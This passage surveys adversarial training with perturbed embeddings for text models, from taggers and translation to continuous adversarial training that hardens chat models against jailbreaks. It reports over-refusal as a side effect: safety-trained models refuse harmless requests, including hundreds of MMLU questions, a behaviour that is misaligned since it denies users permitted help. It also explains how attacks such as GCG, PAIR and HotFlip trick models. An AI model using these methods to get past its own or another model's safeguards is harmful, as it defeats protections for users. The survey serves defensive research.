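Relation scores improved by 0.3 to 1 point, and name scores usually by less. A relation counts as correct only if both names are correct, so better name predictions could explain some of the improvement. They can't explain all of it, because when the name boundaries were given, relation scores rose by 0.98 points while name scores fell slightly.

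Wu, Bamman and Russell had already applied adversarial training to relation extraction in 2017. Su and Vijay-Shanker (2020) report in *Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature* that Wu et al. perturbed only the word embeddings and used distant supervision. Distant supervision labels sentences automatically by assuming that, if a database lists a relation between two names, sentences containing both names express it. Many of these labels are wrong, and adversarial training with a wrong label teaches the model to give the same wrong answer for inputs close to the sentence. *Denoising Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (2018) therefore uses adversarial training over whole sentences to separate informative examples from noisy ones.

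Su and Vijay-Shanker used labels made by people. Their convolutional network summarises the text before, between and after two names, then predicts whether the sentence states a relation between them. Perturbing the word embeddings raised F1 from 75.6 to 76.9 and from 86.4 to 87.1 on two protein-interaction datasets, and from 78.8 to 79.5 on the location of proteins in cells. Adding a second adversarial example per sentence raised F1 by another 0.2 to 0.5 points. They made the second example by adding much smaller random noise to the first. The two were almost identical, so doubling the weight of the adversarial loss might have had the same effect.

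### Do the letters matter?

No published experiment seems to separate the effect of perturbing character embeddings from that of perturbing word embeddings. Yasunaga and colleagues always perturb both, and Bekoulis and colleagues perturb a vector that already combines the two.

The closest test is another comparison by Su and Vijay-Shanker. Their network has no character embeddings, but it has vectors for each word's part of speech, grammatical role, type of name and distance from the two names. When they perturbed these as well as the word embeddings, F1 fell slightly on all three datasets, from 76.9 to 76.7, from 87.1 to 87.0 and from 79.5 to 79.1. They suspect that a perturbation can easily distort such short vectors. The differences are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that perturbing more of the input doesn't necessarily help.

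A proper test would train the same tagger with perturbations to the word embeddings, the character embeddings, both and neither, and search for the best ε in each case. If α were kept fixed instead, leaving out the character embeddings in the 24-word sentence would also shorten the perturbation from 0.77 to 0.49, and either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

There also seems to be no test of the fast gradient method on a transformer that reads characters or bytes, although nothing in the method prevents it. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) measures how well byte-level models withstand character edits, but only to compare architectures. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses among four endings for a passage, its new design averaged 29.00% accuracy over clean and edited text, and a transformer averaged 27.73%. Guessing would give 25%, so there was little room for the edits to lower either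 model's accuracy.

For models that read subwords, perturbing the embeddings seems to give little protection against spelling mistakes. *Small Data, Big Noise* tested this on classifying how two words are related, with 1,000 training examples. Deleting one character reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 89.81% to 60.67%, compared with 60.84% for a model trained with sign-method perturbations of the embeddings. A single missing letter can make the tokeniser split a word into quite different pieces, whose embeddings lie far outside the norm ball.

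The same paper got better results by using the gradient to choose a real edit. For each possible one-character edit, this method computes the dot product of g with the resulting change in the embeddings, then trains on the edit with the highest value. Combined with the ordinary perturbations, it raised accuracy to 65.14% after a deletion, and from 56.82% to 62.80% after a swap of two characters. A character-level model wouldn't have the tokenisation problem, which is a good reason to try the fast gradient method on one.

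### Translation

A translation model has embeddings in both its encoder and its decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence, and the decoder predicts the translation one token at a time, with the preceding tokens as input. During training, these preceding tokens come from a human translation. *Effective Adversarial Regularization for Neural Machine Translation* (Sato, Suzuki and Kiyono, 2019) perturbed the embeddings of the source, the target or both.

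They trained on about 189,000 English-German sentence pairs and used ε = 1 throughout. They also tried virtual adversarial training, but without extra unlabelled text. The table gives BLEU scores for English to German on the 2013 and 2014 test sets, averaged over five models. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

| Model | Perturbed side | Fast gradient method | Virtual adversarial training |
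|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (ordinary: 27.73 / 23.98) | Source | 28.73 / 24.90 | 29.03 / 24.75 |
| | Target | 27.44 / 23.71 | 27.49 / 23.20 |
| | Both | 28.47 / 24.78 | 29.47 / 24.92 |
| Transformer (ordinary: 29.15 / 25.19) | Source | 29.04 / 25.16 | 29.95 / 26.00 |
| | Target | 28.95 / 25.75 | 29.62 / 25.88 |
| | Both | 29.61 / 25.78 | 30.13 / 26.06 |

Perturbing both the source and the target worked best for the transformer and for virtual adversarial training, but with the fast gradient method the LSTM did better when Sato and colleagues perturbed only the source. They nonetheless conclude that perturbing both sides is consistently best. Perturbing only the target made the LSTM worse than ordinary training did. Perturbing both sides may also help partly because the total perturbation is larger. As written, their formulas rescale each side's gradient to length ε separately, so the combined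 perturbation is √2 times as long as a perturbation of one side.

Virtual adversarial training usually outperformed the fast gradient method. Sato and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. The fast gradient perturbation depends on the correct answer, so a model can learn to infer the answer from the perturbation. Virtual adversarial training still improved on ordinary training when they added data by translating German news text back into English. The extra data alone raised the transformer's 2013 score from 29.15 to 30.73, and virtual adversarial training raised it to 31.99.

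*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) perturbs both sides, as Sato and colleagues do, but backpropagates through the construction of the perturbation instead of treating the perturbation as a constant. It reports gains of up to 2 BLEU points over an ordinary transformer when training data are limited.

*Where to Defend?* (2026) trains a transformer that encodes sentences for a noisy radio channel and reconstructs them at the other end, and it measures robustness with BLEU. The fast gradient method protected the model about as well as PGD against moderate attacks, but sometimes did worse against strong ones. The attacks were limited in the max norm, while the fast gradient training used L2, so these results don't isolate the effect of taking one step rather than many. In the same experiments, the first-order estimate of the damage, ε‖g‖₁, correctly ranked three places in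 the network by how far an attack there reduced the BLEU score.

### An exact solution for output embeddings

A language model scores each possible next word i as w_i · h, where w_i is the word's output embedding and h is the last hidden vector. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* perturbs the correct word's output embedding, for which the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

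The probability of the correct word rises with w_i · h and depends on w_i in no other way. The worst δ of length at most ε is therefore the one that lowers δ · h most, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is

δ = −ε h/‖h‖₂

The worst-case perturbation of the correct word's output embedding w_i, with L2 norm at most ε, is −εh/‖h‖₂, where h is the model's hidden state. It lowers the word's score by ε‖h‖₂. The fast gradient method gives the same perturbation, because the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is −(1 − p)h, where p is the probability of the correct word. As in logistic regression, no linear approximation is necessary. The perturbation also needs no extra backward pass, because the forward pass has already computed h.

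Perturbing every word's output embedding by up to ε/2 gives the same result. The correct word's score falls by ε‖h‖₂/2 and all the others rise by that amount. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a softmax, so this is equivalent to lowering the correct word's score alone by ε‖h‖₂.

The perturbation also forces word embeddings apart. If the correct word i still has the highest score after the perturbation, then (w_i − w_j) · h is greater than ε‖h‖₂ for every other word j, which is possible only if w_i and w_j are more than ε apart. In the experiments, ε was only 0.5% of the length of w_i, so this guaranteed distance is too small to explain why the trained embeddings were further from their nearest neighbours than those of an ordinary model.

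Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. With an LSTM, perplexity fell from 57.30 to 55.01 on the Penn Treebank and from 65.80 to 61.56 on WikiText-2, which contains about two million words of Wikipedia articles. On WikiText-103, which is about 50 times larger, it fell from 33.0 to 31.6 with another type of recurrent network. The method also raised the BLEU score of a small German-to-English transformer from 32.47 to 33.61.

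These improvements are larger than most taggers got, and they required almost no extra computation. However, the models' input embeddings also had Gaussian noise, which shrank to zero during training, and the scores for comparison come from earlier papers. Without a run that has the noise but not the adversarial perturbation, it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the exact solution.

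## Do embedding perturbations stand for real changes of text?

A perturbed embedding is almost never the embedding of a word, because a vocabulary of 87,000 words occupies only 87,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The perturbed vector usually stays closer to the original word's embedding than to any other word's, so it doesn't correspond to a different text. Training on such vectors can still make a classifier harder to fool with edited text, especially if the perturbations are larger than usual.

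### How far a perturbation reaches

For an embedding to end up closer to another word, it has to move more than half the distance to that word. In the film-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues, "good" and "bad" had a cosine distance of 0.361 before adversarial training. A normalised embedding with 256 numbers typically has length 16, so two such vectors are about

16 × √(2 × 0.361) ≈ 13.6

apart, and the midpoint is 6.8 away. The perturbation for the whole review has length 5. Even if all of it went to "good", in exactly the right direction, the nearest word would still be "good". Spread evenly over 239 words, it would move each word by 0.32, about 2% of the distance from "good" to "bad".

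Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, found the same in trained models. They compared three ways of perturbing film reviews. With the best settings for each, the perturbed vectors tended to stay closer to their original words than to any others. The perturbed reviews were also only slightly less probable under a language model. Perplexity rose from 117.9 for the original reviews to 122.5 after the ordinary fast gradient method.

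Edited texts lie far outside the norm ball. Replacing 24 of the 239 words with words at a distance of 13.6 moves s by 13.6 × √24 ≈ 67, which is 13 times ε, so training inside the ball never covers such an edit. Adversarial training may still help against these edits, because the first-order effect of replacing a word is the dot product of g with the change in its embedding, and the training makes g smaller. But this relies on the loss staying fairly flat well outside the ball.

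### Rounding to the nearest word

The simplest way to turn perturbed embeddings back into text is to round each vector to the word with the nearest embedding. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* for convolutional classifiers that used GloVe, a set of pre-trained word embeddings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the perturbed embeddings and then on the rounded text. The Reuters task has two topics.

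| Perturbation | Film reviews, before → after rounding | Reuters news, before → after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 98.5 |
| Sign method, ε = 0.25 | 12.1 → 67.7 | 1.5 → 96.8 |
| Sign method, ε = 0.40 | 12.1 → 13.3 | 1.5 → 65.0 |
| Gradient, factor 15 | 68.9 → 85.4 | 77.5 → 79.9 |
| Gradient, factor 100 | 59.3 → 79.6 | 63.5 → 65.2 |

At ε = 0.25, rounding undid nearly all the damage on Reuters and most of it on film reviews. GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, so this perturbation moves each word a Euclidean distance of 4.3, and ε = 0.40 moves it 6.9. Many words in the film reviews evidently pass the midpoint between these two distances.

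When the noise was based on the gradient itself, most of the damage on Reuters remained after rounding. Gong and colleagues describe this noise as proportional to the gradient. If they didn't normalise it, texts with a steep loss may have moved far enough to change words, while the others barely moved. That would also explain why scaling the gradient by 100 did only moderately more damage than scaling it by 15.

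The rounded texts often make no sense. The nearest vector can belong to any of about 2.2 million entries, and in one review "cliché" became "TahitiNut". Other replacements are readable but change the facts. A review's closing score of 4/10 became 7/10, and a report about vermin eating China's grain stocks became one about gas stocks. The grain report was in a dataset where "grain" is one of the topics, so a classifier may be right to change its answer.

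### Choosing the replacement with the gradient

Rounding first chooses a direction and then looks for a word. It is also possible to score the available words directly. If w is the embedding of the current word, ŵ that of a candidate and g the part of the gradient that belongs to this position, replacing the word changes the loss by approximately

(ŵ − w) · g

One backpropagation gives g for every position, and a matrix multiplication then scores every candidate.

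*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to change single characters. It represents characters as one-hot vectors, so changing character a to b adds 1 at b and subtracts 1 at a. The estimated rise in loss is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a, which equals the dot product above when an embedding table follows. *HotFlip* treats an insertion or deletion as a series of character changes, since all later letters in the word shift by one place. With N changes the combined vector has length √(2N), and the method divides by this length so that the number of changes alone doesn't raise the score.

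Choosing the word with the highest score can give a very different result from rounding. In the earlier two-word example, the gradient for the second word is about (−0.54, −1.08). Suppose one candidate differs from this word by (−0.1, −0.3) and another by (−3, 1). The first scores 0.38 and the second 0.54, so the second is chosen, though it is ten times as far away and almost at right angles to the gradient. Scoring therefore tends to favour distant words, for which the linear estimate is least reliable and the meaning is most likely to differ.

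Character changes usually leave a text readable. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a report about the Soweto township changed its predicted topic from world news to science and technology. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to classify such texts, the changes lowered median accuracy only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Replacing whole words is harder because it can change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie". The researchers therefore required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they excluded very common function words. Under these rules, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Even then, a replacement could alter the meaning, as when "exudes none of the charm" became "infuses none of the charm".

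Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, measured how much meaning is lost when the input to a translation model is perturbed. Choosing replacements by gradient score without restrictions changed the French for "Why do this?" into the French for "building do this?". They also tested attacks that could only replace a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours, or only swap letters within it. The table gives results for a word-based LSTM translating French into English, with three replacements per sentence. Similarity is measured by chrF, which scores shared character sequences from 0 to 100.

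| Allowed replacements | Similarity of edited to original French | Drop in translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6% |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 77.6 | 15.2% |
| Letter swaps | 86.6 | 23.6% |

People rated some of the French pairs for meaning, and 90% of those they considered essentially equal had a similarity above 78. The average similarity was below 78 for unrestricted replacements and just below it for nearest neighbours. Letter swaps damaged the translation almost as much but changed the source much less.

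The loss of meaning also matters in training, because the original translation is the wrong target for an edited sentence that means something else. Michel and colleagues trained on equal parts of original and edited sentences, always with the original translation as the target. Training with letter swaps reduced the damage from letter swaps from 23.6% to 16.1%, while training with unrestricted replacements raised it slightly, to 24.9%.

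### Moving towards real words

Sato and colleagues kept the perturbation continuous but limited its directions. For each word they take the ten nearest words and compute a vector d_k of length 1 towards each. The word's perturbation is

r = Σ_k α_k d_k

and the method applies the fast gradient formula to the weights α instead of the embeddings. The gradient with respect to α_k is d_k · g. This is the score from the previous method divided by the distance to the candidate, so distant words no longer have an advantage.

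The weights show which replacement each perturbation resembles most. In a positive review, the method moved "better" towards "worse". In a sentence with a grammatical error, it moved "practise" towards "play", the correct word. With the ordinary method, the perturbation of "practise" was closest to the direction of "UNFORTUNETELY", and that of the end-of-text marker was closest to the direction of "Analyze".

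In both of the sensible examples, fully replacing the word would change the correct label. A review that says "worse" may no longer be positive, and a sentence with "play" no longer has that error. The original label remains reasonable during training only because the embedding moves a small part of the way toward the replacement word.

Limiting the perturbation directions did little harm to accuracy. The error was 6.08% on IMDB, compared with 6.12% for the ordinary method, and 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 15.84%. On DBpedia it was 0.99%, slightly higher than the 0.94% with no perturbation. On grammatical error detection, the two methods scored almost the same.

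The perturbed vector still doesn't correspond to a word, because it combines up to ten directions and a weight can be negative, which moves the embedding away from a neighbour. Barham and Feizi therefore project each word's perturbation onto the direction of the neighbour it best matches, and keep only the longest quarter of the perturbations in a review. Perplexity then rose to 119.0, compared with 123.9 for the method of Sato and colleagues. Classification error was 6.46%, compared with 6.42% for both earlier methods and 7.31% without adversarial training.

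In Barham and Feizi's comparison, the most realistic adversarial examples gave no improvement over the others. This result doesn't support their suggestion that more realistic examples regularise better. The comparison does show that the regularising effect remains when three quarters of the words stay fixed and the rest can move in only a few directions.

### Restricting the gradient to synonyms

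Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution*, again replace words completely, but only with synonyms. They adjust GloVe vectors with an existing method that pushes antonyms apart, and count two words as synonyms if their adjusted vectors are at most 0.5 apart. The attack works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient for every word in the text.
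2. For each word, find the synonym with the highest (ŵ − w) · g.
3. Make the single replacement with the highest score in the whole text.
4. Repeat until the classifier is wrong, changing no more than a quarter of the words.

The candidates always come from the synonyms of the original word, so repeated replacements can't drift steadily away from its meaning. On news articles, the attack reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5%. A genetic search reduced it to 30.0%, but took 965 seconds for 200 texts, compared with 8 seconds for the attack.

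A list of synonyms for each word doesn't account for context. A good substitute for "run" in "run a company" is wrong in "a run of bad luck", and none of the four steps checks grammar. Li and colleagues also point out that neighbours in GloVe aren't necessarily synonyms, especially if an attack considers many of them.

The speed makes it practical to generate new edited texts throughout training. Training on them raised the convolutional classifier's accuracy under the genetic attack from 30.0% to 75.0%, and adding a penalty on differences between the outputs for clean and edited text raised it to 88.0%. The test used only 200 articles, and the defence had its own list of likely replacements. Li and colleagues tested three other defences that rely on synonym lists, and these did 11 to 16 points worse under TextFooler when they didn't have the attacker's list.

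### Testing embedding-trained classifiers on edited text

Training on perturbed embeddings needs no synonym list. In a 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with many defences and attacked them all under the same limits. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in a film review, and the number of queries and the change in meaning were also capped. The table shows accuracy in per cent under TextFooler and under BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model.

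| Training | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | Reviews, TextFooler | Reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| With texts from an attack | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB, more steps and no size limit | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

All three embedding methods helped in every column, and none reduced accuracy on clean text. On film reviews, they did better than training on texts from an actual attack. But with the usual settings, the classifiers were still easy to fool, probably because researchers had chosen those settings to improve accuracy on clean text.

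The size of the perturbation seems to explain much of the difference between the FreeLB versions. In a separate test, Li and colleagues changed only the norm limit for PGD. Accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with a limit of 0.01, 43.6% with 0.1 and 45.2% with 1. Removing the limit gave the same result as a limit of 1, because the steps were too short for the perturbation to reach that length. Clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. Larger perturbations didn't always help, though. On news articles under BERT-Attack, ordinary FreeLB did slightly better than the version without a limit.

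### From 26.3% to 70.8%

Yang and colleagues report much higher robustness from a one-step method. It differs from the basic fast gradient method mainly in that it starts from a small random shift whose signs match those of the previous epoch's perturbation of the same text. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) under the TextFooler attack.

| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD | One step, random start | One step, start from previous epoch |
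|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 24.5 | 26.3 | 67.3 | 70.8 |
| AGNEWS | 20.5 | 37.2 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| QNLI | 5.3 | 28.1 | 44.8 | 48.3 |

The comparison doesn't show that one step is better than several, because Yang and colleagues copied the ordinary and PGD results from *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022). They built on the same code but attacked their own random sample of 800 texts per dataset, and several training settings differ.

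The starting point explains little of the gap. On IMDB, the new start added 3.5 of the 44.5 points that separate PGD from the full method. With 800 texts, such a difference has a sampling error of up to about 2.3 points. On AGNEWS, the random start did slightly better under two other attacks.

The number of epochs may matter more. Yang and colleagues found that robustness rose quickly and then levelled off after about 30 epochs, so the PGD models, which trained for only 10, may have stopped too early. Comparing models at equal training time is fair for someone with a fixed computing budget, but it doesn't separate the effect of using one step from that of training for more epochs. They report no result for ordinary fine-tuning over 30 epochs.

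Perturbation size is another possible cause. The one-step method used ε = 0.2, and Yang and colleagues don't give the size for the PGD models. In the test by Li and colleagues, raising the limit on perturbation size tenfold doubled PGD's accuracy under attack.

Results for PGD also vary greatly between papers. On IMDB it added 15.7 points in the benchmark of Li and colleagues but only 1.8 in the copied results. On AGNEWS it added 5.7 points in the benchmark and 16.7 in the copied results. Ordinary BERT scored 10.3% on IMDB in the benchmark and 24.5% in the copied results, although the benchmark's extra limits should have made the attack weaker. Changing ordinary training without perturbing anything can evidently have a large effect too. The method in *Flooding-X* only keeps the training loss from falling to zero, and it reached 40.5% on IMDB.

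A second experiment gives better evidence that the one-step method protects a classifier at all. Yang and colleagues used GBDA, an attack that has full access to the model and uses its gradients to search for replacement words, and they mark none of these results as copied. Under this attack, accuracy on IMDB was 0.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 46.8% after one-step training, and on AGNEWS it rose from 0.4% to 26.5%. Such attacks can fail because training has made the gradients uninformative, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TextFooler needs only the model's outputs and it also became much less successful.

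The exact perturbation may not matter much. When Yang and colleagues recomputed each text's perturbation only every third epoch and reused it in between, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB and from 62.3% to 60.1% on AGNEWS. A control with random noise of the same size would therefore be especially useful, but neither they nor Li and colleagues report one. Isolating the effect of PGD's extra steps would require training one-step and PGD models for the same number of epochs, tuning ε separately for each, and running the same attack on the same texts.

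### Letters and tags

Ebrahimi and colleagues made the most direct comparison for changes to letters. They adapted the fast gradient method to the character embeddings of a news classifier, then attacked the resulting classifier with the strongest version of their own search.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.2% |
| Perturbed character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.4% |
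| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.6% |
| Character changes chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.3% |

Perturbing the embeddings helped more than training on random typing errors, but much less than training on real character changes chosen by the gradient. Training on those real changes had an advantage because the attack used the same kind of edit. Changing a letter also has effects far outside a small norm ball. After "past" became "pas!t", the nearest words to the network's vector for it included "pasturing" and "pasture".

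The evidence for subword models is mixed. Yang and colleagues' one-step BERT model had 75.0% accuracy on IMDB under TextBugger, an attack that changes both letters and words, compared with a copied result of 48.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. But in *Small Data, Big Noise*, embedding perturbations gave almost no protection against a single deleted letter. The best perturbation size in that paper was about 0.011 in L2 length, against 0.2 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so the perturbations may have been too small to help.

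These experiments test classifiers, and there is much less evidence for taggers. Sato and colleagues turned some of their perturbations into real edits and found sentences that fooled their grammatical-error tagger. It correctly marked "choose" as an error in "thank you for having choose such good places", but missed the error when they changed the word to "choosing". They give no success rate, so these examples can't show whether adversarial training made the tagger more robust. Adversarial training also may not help with misspellings, which often produce words absent from the tagger's training data. Yasunaga and colleagues found that it did not meaningfully improve results on such words, though it did help with the words next to them.

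## How is the idea used with large language models?

Safety researchers use a multi-step variant of the fast gradient method to make chat models harder to trick. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), they perturb the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful answer more likely, and train the model to refuse anyway. This makes some text attacks succeed much less often, but others still often work, and the trained models usually become less helpful.

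### Why safety training returned to embeddings

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get round this by rewording a request or adding text to it. Adversarial training needs fresh attacks on the current model throughout training, and finding them in text is slow. R2D2, an adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, used a search called GCG that appends tokens to the request. GCG uses the gradient to choose candidate replacements for these tokens, as *HotFlip* does, but then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to find the best one.

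Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues introduced CAT in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one R2D2 attack, compared with 10 of each for one of their own. They report that a variant called CAPO needs 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over the whole of training. The same count gives about 700 times fewer for CAT.

The practical saving seems to be much smaller. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on 7-billion-parameter models, a factor of ten. One reason may be that R2D2 does not renew its attacks at every training step, although the count assumes it does.

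### Pushing towards harm, training towards refusal

Each safety example has a harmful request with embeddings s, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack looks for the perturbation r that solves

maximise log p(ŷ | s + r), with ‖rᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

where rᵢ is the part of r that belongs to token i. The model then trains on the loss

−½ log p(y | s + r) + ½ log p(ŷ | s + r) − log p(yᵤ | sᵤ)

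The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. In the third, sᵤ is an ordinary request and yᵤ a good answer to it. Without this term, the model could do well by refusing everything. There are seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it forever. In early experiments it tended to dominate, and some models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each of the first two terms, below which further reductions hardly count.

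CAPO needs no ordinary examples, because it compares the model with its original version p₀:

h = log [p(y | s + r) / p₀(y | s)] − log [p(ŷ | s + r) / p₀(ŷ | s)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25 it is lowest at h = 2, where the trained model's odds of giving the refusal rather than the harmful answer under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. The loss rises again above h = 2, so training does not keep pushing these odds higher.

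### What remains of the fast gradient method

The perturbation still follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the embeddings, but the loss is different. In a classifier, the fast gradient method makes the correct label less likely. A language model has many possible answers, so making a refusal less likely might only produce some other harmless reply. CAT therefore perturbs the embeddings to make a particular harmful answer more likely.

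The size limit also differs in that it applies to each token separately, so the perturbation of a 20-token request can have a total length of about 4.5ε.

Finally, CAT normally takes ten steps of projected gradient descent. In the version used by Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, each step is

rᵢ ← Π( rᵢ + η gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖₂ )

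where gᵢ is the gradient of log p(ŷ | s + r) for token i, and Π shrinks rᵢ to length ε if it is longer. They use η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. A single step with η = ε, starting from zero, would be the fast gradient method with a separate norm for each token.

Xhonneux and colleagues describe signed gradient steps instead, and set ε relative to the average size of the model's token embeddings. Their main text gives ε = 0.1 for two of the models, but the appendix lists 0.3 for the same models under CAT, so it is worth trying both values when repeating the experiment.

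They tested a single step on Gemma-2B with CAPO. One-step training reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, while ten-step training reduced it to 17.5%. With 40 test requests, the difference is three successes against seven, too few to show that one step is better. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks fell slightly more with one step. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the score fell by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten.

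The one-step model was tested only against GCG, an attack that relies on gradients. One-step training can make gradients misleading, as it does in image classifiers that undergo catastrophic overfitting, so a test with a gradient-free attack would be useful. According to the pass counts in the same paper, using one step would cut CAPO's computation to a quarter but CAT's only to about half, because most of a CAT batch consists of ordinary requests.

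### Protection and its price

The table shows results for CAT before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 |
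| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 6.27 → 6.04 |

CAT protected well against attacks that add tokens but much less reliably against attacks that rewrite the request. CAPO did better on Phi-3-mini, where GCG and PAIR both failed on all 40 requests.

These gains depend on the perturbations. Gemma trained with CAPO's loss but no perturbation was only 2.5 points more robust to GCG than the original model, a difference of one request. The experiment had no random-noise control, so it doesn't show how much the gradient direction matters.

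Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma. This is weak evidence that evaluations can use embedding attacks in place of text attacks, which take more compute. When the researchers removed the limit on perturbation size, embedding attacks broke every model, so CAT does not protect a model against someone who has its weights.

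Some of the lost usefulness comes from refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 simple requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them, and a similar model trained on perturbed embeddings answered 99%. But when they asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308, the embedding-trained model refused 217, and the original model refused none. MMLU is usually run without the chat format, so these refusals can go undetected.

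### A theory of why it transfers to text

Fu and Wang ask why training on shifted embeddings should help against text attacks. They study a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) generated by a rule y = w · x, followed by a new x. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. An embedding matrix W multiplies each x before the attention layer.

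Training perturbs each embedding Wxᵢ by at most ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the last M of the original inputs xᵢ by at most ρ each, which stands in for adding tokens to a prompt. The error under attack is then at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, and it is also lower when the singular values are closer together. With ε = 1, the fraction is 41 for singular values of 1 and 3, but 1.9 if both are 2.

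The one-dimensional case shows how the protection works. If the inputs have variance 1 and the prompt is long, Fu and Wang's solution for the trained model becomes

prediction = k · w · x, where k = W²/(W² + ε²)

With W = 1, k is 0.8 at ε = 0.5, 0.5 at ε = 1 and 0.1 at ε = 3. Training on larger perturbations makes the model respond less to the examples in its prompt, so an attacker who shifts them changes the prediction less. But it also shrinks the predictions on clean prompts towards zero, and at very large ε the model predicts close to zero for any prompt.

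The theorem does not account for this drawback. The constant in the proof is twice the error of a model that always answers zero, so the bound can't show that the trained model is any better than that. Also, k depends only on the ratio of W to ε, so making the embeddings ten times as long cancels a tenfold increase in ε. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to close this same loophole.

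Real chat models are very different from this setting, as they have softmax attention, many layers and feed-forward blocks, and their inputs are not Gaussian. The theory is about squared error in a regression, where there is no harmful answer to aim at and no refusal. Even for the linear model, the solution minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse. The assumption that the embedding has no more dimensions than the input does fit language models, since a one-hot vector over a vocabulary is usually much longer than an embedding.

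The theory makes it plausible that CAT works by reducing sensitivity, and that too large a radius makes a model less useful. In an experiment in the same paper, CAT did make Vicuna-7B rapidly less useful as the radius ε rose towards 0.1.

### The regulariser on six models

The preference for similar singular values led Fu and Wang to add a penalty to the CAT loss:

β Σᵢ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the mean singular value of the model's embedding matrix. The table compares CAT with and without this penalty. Attack success is the average over six attacks. The win rate is how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

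| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | With penalty | Win rate: original | CAT | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
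| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful and slightly less robust, while Llama-2 and Qwen became more robust and slightly less useful. But no model improved on both measures, and Llama-3.1 and Gemma got worse on both.

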